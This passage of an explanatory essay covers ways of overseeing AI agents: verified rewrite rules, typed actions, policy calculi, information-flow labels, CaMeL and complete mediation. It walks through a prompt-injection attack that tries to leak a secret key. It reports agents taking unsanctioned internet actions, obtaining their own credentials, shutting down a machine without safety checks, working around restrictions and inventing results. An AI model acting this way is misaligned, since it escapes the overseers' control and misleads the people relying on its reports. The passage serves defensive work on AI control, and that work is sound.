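This is safe because the test depends only on who the customer is. It would be wrong for a test on the total, such as "spent more than $1,000". A customer with three orders of $400 passes that test, but none of the orders would pass on its own.

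RuleScript builds this restriction into the rule. The rule contains a placeholder P for the test, and P can depend only on the customer and the review, not on the total. Other placeholders stand for the tables, the way of grouping rows and the calculation. QED proves that the old and new queries return the same results whatever fills the placeholders. To apply the rule, software only has to find values for the placeholders that make the rule match the query. If it can't find any, it leaves the query unchanged.

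Pan and colleagues rewrote 33 rules from Calcite, the library behind several of the query systems described earlier, and QED verified all of them. They then used the same rules in three database systems. RuleScript doesn't yet cover operations that depend on the order of rows, such as sorting.

### When a new operation adds to what must be trusted

Adding a 34th rule built from the same basic operations doesn't enlarge RuleScript's trusted base, because users still rely on the same prover and connecting software. They could even let a hostile AI write the rule, because a false rule would fail the proof, assuming the prover has no bugs.

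RuleScript also lets users define new database operations in terms of the basic ones. For example, the step that keeps only customers with a one-star review is a *semi-join*, defined as "keep each row on the left for which some row on the right passes the test". Pan and colleagues say such definitions don't increase what users must trust. That is true of the proof, because RuleScript replaces the new operation with its definition before calling QED.

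But the database runs its own version of a semi-join, so an engineer has to write a short piece of code that recognises this version and extracts its parts. If that code has a bug, or the definition differs from what the database does, QED may prove a rule that gives wrong answers in practice. A new database operation therefore adds a little to the trusted base, although many rules can share the addition.

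ForTress adds to the trusted base, because people have to compare each Lean statement with the Python code that implements the rule. Its proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover a computer's rounding errors. If a rule has only passed tests, as in Cummins and colleagues' experiment, the whole rule is part of the trusted base.

### Objections to relying on the record

A reviewer can miss the overall purpose of a long list of valid steps. Suppose an agent is allowed to set the tax rate anywhere between 0% and 30%, and it raises the rate by a tenth of a percentage point in each of 40 entries. Each entry looks minor, but together they raise the rate from 20% to 24%. Software can compare the first version with the last and report the net change in one line. It can also combine several renames of the same function into one.

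Large reorganisations are harder to summarise, since 300 moves between files may have no accurate short description. Agents also make many refactorings that their task doesn't need. A team could require the agent to list, before it starts, the folders it will change and the kinds of operation it will use. Software could then reject any operation outside that plan, so the reviewer would have only a short plan to judge.

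A label such as "safe refactoring" might also make reviewers careless. None of the studies above measured this, but the risk seems real, given that RAID's labels for moves and extractions were wrong 13.2% of the time. The label should come from software that has replayed the operation, never from the agent being reviewed, and its wording should be specific, such as "same outputs; running time not checked". A reviewer of cryptographic code would then know to check the running time. Teams could also read a random sample of the hidden changes in full to help find bugs in the tool.

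A record of operations doesn't include reasons. ReviewFactor had the same limitation. It separated refactorings from other changes but gave no information about their quality, as *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021) notes. An agent can add an explanation to each entry, but a replay can't confirm that the explanation is true. The reviewer has to judge whether the operation plausibly follows from the original request.

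Neither a record of operations nor an ordinary diff includes the agent's reasons. A diff also leaves out everything the agent tried without success, whereas a tool can record refused requests as well as successful ones. If an agent sent 300 rename requests that the tool refused because they would have broken the program, a reviewer would have good reason to investigate, even if the final diff contained only one harmless rename.

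## Agents that act outside source code

An agent that works for the billing company may have to refund a customer, send a reminder or restart a server. These jobs are all meant to change something, so an overseer can't check them by testing whether everything behaves as it did before. Checked operations can still help, but they need a different kind of guarantee. They also depend more on the third premise, that the AI has no other way to act, because an agent with access to email, payments and the web can often produce the same effect in several ways.

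### What takes the place of "same behaviour"

A *typed action* does for these jobs what a refactoring operation does for code. Suppose the agent can request `refund(invoice, amount)`. Its designers have to supply four things:

- *Types.* The first input must be an invoice and the second a sum of money.
- *Preconditions.* The customer has paid the invoice, and the refund is no larger than the payment.
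- *A stated effect.* The money goes back to that customer, and nothing else changes.
- *A policy.* The agent may refund up to $100 by itself but needs a person's approval for more.

Even if the preconditions show that the refund makes sense, the policy may not allow this agent to make it. In *AeonBox*, Fonseca proposes confining agents with *liquid types*. A liquid type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, as in "a number from 0 to 100". With that type, a checker would reject a refund of $5,000 much as it would reject text in place of a number.

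A rename tool works on a fixed version of a program, but the outside world can change between the check and the action. Course slides from UT Austin give an example in which a person approves the release of grades for 120 students, and one score changes before the tool publishes them. The slides recommend tying each approval to exact content, targets and conditions, and checking these again immediately before acting.

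An operation's stated effect is also harder to guarantee outside source code. A developer can prove what a rename tool does to a program, but not that a bank will carry out a refund exactly once. If the connection fails after a refund tool sends its request, the tool may have no record of whether the money has moved, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

Some actions outside source code, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way a bad refactoring can. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, therefore lists nine kinds of capability, such as reading files and making payments, and separates file changes that software can roll back from those it can't. By default, a person must approve every irreversible action. Metere also requires the observed effects to match the approved actions in the log one for one. An effect with no log entry would show that the agent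 had bypassed the approval process. Metere works for a company that makes this kind of software and based the design on its product.

### How many mistakes simple preconditions catch

The simplest preconditions test only whether software can carry out an action as written. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports two studies that measured how well such tests work.

The first used 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, for 482 programs. A fifth of the commands were valid. The rest were split equally among four faults: a program that didn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long-form option, and an invalid short-form option. The verifier checked the syntax, looked for the program and compared the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the faulty commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A typical check took less than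 three thousandths of a second.

When Althoubi had the verifier ignore one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0%. The verifier missed no additional faults, but only because none of the planted faults involved this kind of option. The syntax and program checks produced no false alarms and caught half of the faults, but this share reflects the equal mix of four faults in the test.

The second study applied 640 edits to 224 Python files and compared ways of specifying where an edit should go. When edits used line numbers, moving the code by one line caused 99.1% of them to corrupt the file without an error message. When edits used function names, 12.7% changed the wrong function even in an unaltered file, because several functions shared a name. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never went to the wrong place, and they failed with an error if the quoted text no longer matched.

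Althoubi also built a tool that refuses ambiguous edits. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

The same approach would suit refunds. An agent that asks to refund "the third invoice on the list" may refund the wrong customer if the list changes. If the request gives the invoice number and the customer's name instead, the tool can refuse when the two don't match.

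A valid command may still be harmful, as Althoubi acknowledges. These checks would pass a command that deletes every invoice, for example. They also rely on the agent making only honest mistakes. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the studies don't show how many errors such checks would prevent in practice.

### The Finite Action Calculus

A policy can forbid valid actions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give a general scheme for enforcing one, which they call a *Finite Action Calculus*. It has four parts:

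**F = (A, T, P, σ)**

A is a finite set of action types, T gives the types of their inputs, and P is a set of policy rules. The function σ takes an action, its inputs and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes who the user is and where the data came from. Ordinary software, not a language model, calculates σ, so a persuasive argument can't change the answer.

Bhattarai and Vu's example is a research assistant with six actions, including reading a document, sending an email and *declassifying* data, which means approving its release. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a PDF, and an attacker has hidden text in the PDF that tells the assistant to email them a secret key from the user's computer. This kind of attack, in which a model follows instructions contained in material it was only supposed to read, is called *prompt injection*. If it fools the model,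 the request goes through three phases:

1. **Propose.** The model asks to send an email to the attacker with the key in the body. The action is on the list and its inputs have the right types, but nothing has happened yet.
2. **Decide.** The software looks up where the body came from. It finds a file with the label "confidential" and no approved declassification, so σ returns "deny".
3. **Execute.** If σ had returned "allow", a trusted adapter would have turned the request into a real call to the mail server. Instead, the software records the refusal and the labels that caused it.

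Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If σ is correct, contains no language model and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is outside A or that σ denies. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the hard part is making them true. They set targets for a working system, such as blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but report no tests.

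They also state that the guarantee covers authorisation, not harm in general. Someone with permission to send emails can still send a cruel or dishonest one. Although A is finite, the body of an email can contain any text, so this typed action includes free-form generation.

### Two permitted steps that add up to a leak

Any sequence of behaviour-preserving operations also preserves behaviour, but a sequence of permitted actions can do something that should not be permitted. Suppose the billing company's policy lets the agent read customers' files and email the company's outside accountant. Each permission seems reasonable, but together they let the agent read Ann's bank details and email them to the accountant, who has no right to see them.

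Permission to send an email takes no account of what the agent has already read, so the overseer has to make each decision depend on the agent's history. Suppose every file has a label and every recipient a clearance: 0 for public, 1 for internal and 2 for confidential. Let h be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far, starting at 0. The rules are then:

- **read(file):** allow, and raise h to the file's label if that is higher.
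- **send(recipient):** allow only if h is no greater than the recipient's clearance.

The accountant has clearance 1. Once the agent reads Ann's bank details, which have label 2, h becomes 2 and the software blocks the email. If the agent emails the accountant before reading the file, the software allows both steps and nothing leaks.

Under these rules, no recipient gets anything above their clearance, however many steps the agent takes. Reading sends nothing out, and an email can contain only what the agent has read, all of it with label h or lower. This assumes that the labels are right, that the agent starts with no secrets and that it can send data only through `send`. The guarantee covers only the property that the overseer stated, so two permitted actions could still combine to cause some other harm.

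The rules are also restrictive. After the agent has read a single confidential file, it can't email the accountant about anything, even to arrange a meeting. Bhattarai and Vu's declassification step can allow such emails, provided that a person or a reliable rule determines what to release.

Rules that depend on an agent's history are easy to get wrong. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules requires the user's confirmation before the agent reads confidential data, but only if the agent's most recent input was untrusted. As written, the rule would stop applying once the agent read something trusted, even though an attacker's earlier instructions could still be influencing the model. Researchers are actively developing *stateful* policy engines, which keep a record of earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) describes one with machine-checked proofs.

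### CaMeL: turning a request into a program

Tracking each piece of data separately is less restrictive than keeping one label for the whole agent. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) do this with a system called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks, "Send Ann's May invoice to the address in her latest email." One language model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. In simplified form:

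```
mail    = latest_email(sender="Ann")
address = extract(mail, "address for the invoice")
invoice = get_invoice(customer="Ann", month="May")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The `extract` step uses a second language model, which reads the email but can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

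If an attacker has hidden "delete all invoices" in the email, the instruction has no effect, because the first model wrote the program without seeing that text. The attacker may still cause the second model to return the wrong address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the policy can require the user's confirmation before the agent sends the invoice there. The agent can still use other data freely, such as a public price list.

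Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the restriction. (An early version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL.) The loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the benchmark may not represent the jobs that companies want to give agents.

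CaMeL works least well on requests such as "do whatever Ann's email asks", because the first model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains. If it read the email, the attacker could influence the program again. CaMeL also doesn't prevent the second model from giving the user a false summary, since this requires no forbidden action.

### Whether the agent has another way to act

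*Complete mediation* means that every action passes through the check. CaMeL's guarantee and the theorem about the Finite Action Calculus both assume it. If an agent has a perfectly checked `send_email` action but can also run its own programs on a computer with an open internet connection, it can use those programs to send data without the check.

Recent incidents suggest that capable agents use such routes. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. The test environment already allowed them to do more than the institute intended, so they didn't have to break out of it. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use also includes actions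 on real websites. In most of those cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

These incidents show that an overseer shouldn't expect an agent to stay within a list of approved actions just because the list exists. They don't rule out complete mediation, because these agents had general access to computers or the web.

#### Microsoft's cloud repair agent

Microsoft has an agent that investigates and repairs faults in its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) explains how the company moved most of the controls on the agent to places it can't reach.

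It did so after several failures that involved no attacker. In one, the agent obtained new login credentials for itself when its old ones expired, and in another it sent a test image to an outside website. The agent also shut down a virtual machine after some of the required safety checks had become unavailable. Microsoft had relied on the agent to follow the procedure. A tool that ran the checks itself, as preconditions, could have refused the shutdown.

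The agent's code now runs in a separate virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections unless the policy permits them. The real credentials stay outside the virtual machine. When the agent needs to log in to a service, it receives a single-use substitute that works only for one call, destination and operation. Software at the boundary exchanges the substitute for the real credential. An agent that finds an unexpected route to a protected service therefore has nothing to log in with. Public websites need no login, so Microsoft also needs the block on outgoing connections.

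Microsoft lets the agent read data without asking, requires a person's approval for changes and blocks deletions. The company considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a vital one. It is developing a separate guard that would assess each operation, its target and the evidence supporting the operation. Microsoft describes this guard as the least settled part of the design.

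Even after this redesign, Microsoft found gaps. In one case, the agent could still carry out a blocked action through another channel. In another, an outside tool's behavior could change after Microsoft had approved the tool. An overseer has to keep checking that mediation is complete, because every new tool or connection may open a route around the controls.

#### Proving what a policy permits

NVIDIA's OpenShell also puts the agent in a sandbox and checks its outgoing requests from outside the sandbox. It can let an agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same connection. NVIDIA explains that an agent blocked by a rule can propose a new one, but a person has to approve it.

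The approver needs to know what the new rule would permit, which may be more than the agent's explanation suggests. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes work on using logic to answer this question. The aim is to prove:

**requests the new policy permits ⊆ requests the boundary permits**

The people who run the agent set the boundary. A solver looks for a request that the policy would allow but the boundary wouldn't. If it finds one, the approver has a concrete example to consider. If it shows that none exists, the policy stays within the boundary.

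Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that no checkable rulebook can do as much for arbitrary programs, but a policy language can be simple enough to avoid this problem. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as a reason for choosing Cedar, in which software can always settle such comparisons. In November 2026, policies that depend on the order of events, like the rule about reading a file and then sending an email, were not yet available.

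The proof covers only the permissions that the policy describes. For example, an agent with permission only to read from an outside server could still leak a customer's name by requesting a web address that contains it. The prover would not detect this leak unless the model of permissions accounted for data sent in web addresses.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, based on three components:

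- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the refund action, the stated effect is a small world model covering one bank transfer, the policy is a specification, and the software that checks requests against the policy is a simple verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to systems whose actions could have far wider consequences.

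The main objection is that neither the world nor human intentions can be described precisely enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about a physical system can be no better than the model and measurements it relies on. He argues that for a biological or social system, these will be rough approximations at best. Writing the specification is also difficult, because people find it hard to say exactly what they want, even for simple tasks.

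Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no model will be complete but don't think one has to be. A model can allow for a range of possibilities where the facts are uncertain, and the proof then has to cover all of them. The guarantee can also limit the probability of harm instead of promising that none will occur. A specification can rule out particular serious harms without capturing everything people value, and AI systems can help write both the model and the specification for people to inspect.

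This reply is convincing for narrow systems, such as a payment system or a robot in a fenced area, which engineers can describe well enough to prove useful properties of them. It is less convincing for an agent that writes to people, because the effect of a message depends on what its readers do. A model that allowed for every possible reaction could rule out harm from very few emails, so the verifier would have to block nearly all of them. A model that allowed for fewer reactions would have to predict human behaviour, and nobody knows how to prove such predictions correct.

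### FormalJudge: turning intent into checkable statements

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, tackle the problem of intent with help from language models. Their system examines what an agent did and decides whether it followed the user's instructions:

1. A language model divides the instructions into small factual questions.
2. Ordinary software answers those it can, such as prices and dates, by reading the agent's records. The model answers the rest.
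3. The model writes the user's requirements as logical rules.
4. A solver determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if they fly, the hotel stay must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March.

| Requirement | Rule | With the facts filled in | Result |
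|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | total cost ≤ budget | 750 ≤ 800 | Satisfied |
| Dates | if flying, check-in ≥ arrival | 15 March ≥ 16 March | Violated |

The system correctly rejects the booking, but the second rule doesn't match what the user said. It would accept a hotel stay starting on 18 March, which would leave the traveller with nowhere to sleep for two nights. The rule should have required the two dates to be equal. The solver can't detect this kind of mistake, just as Lean can't detect that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

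Zhou and colleagues tested the system, running on Claude Opus 4.5, on records from seven agents in three benchmarks. The system was between 5 and 31 percentage points more accurate than the same model giving a verdict directly. It did best at spotting agents that had invented their results, with 90% to 97% accuracy. On everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, it was 64% to 82% accurate.

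Those figures measure agreement with a majority vote of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so nobody knows how often people would have agreed. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the two steps that rely on a language model, dividing up the instructions and extracting the facts.

They also sent the rules and any violations back to the agents so that they could try again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's score for safe behaviour rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. But an agent that revises its work to satisfy the rules can also satisfy a rule that is wrong. In the Paris example, it could pass by moving the hotel booking to 18 March. A user who saw the rule in plain words before the agent booked anything would have a good chance of noticing the error.
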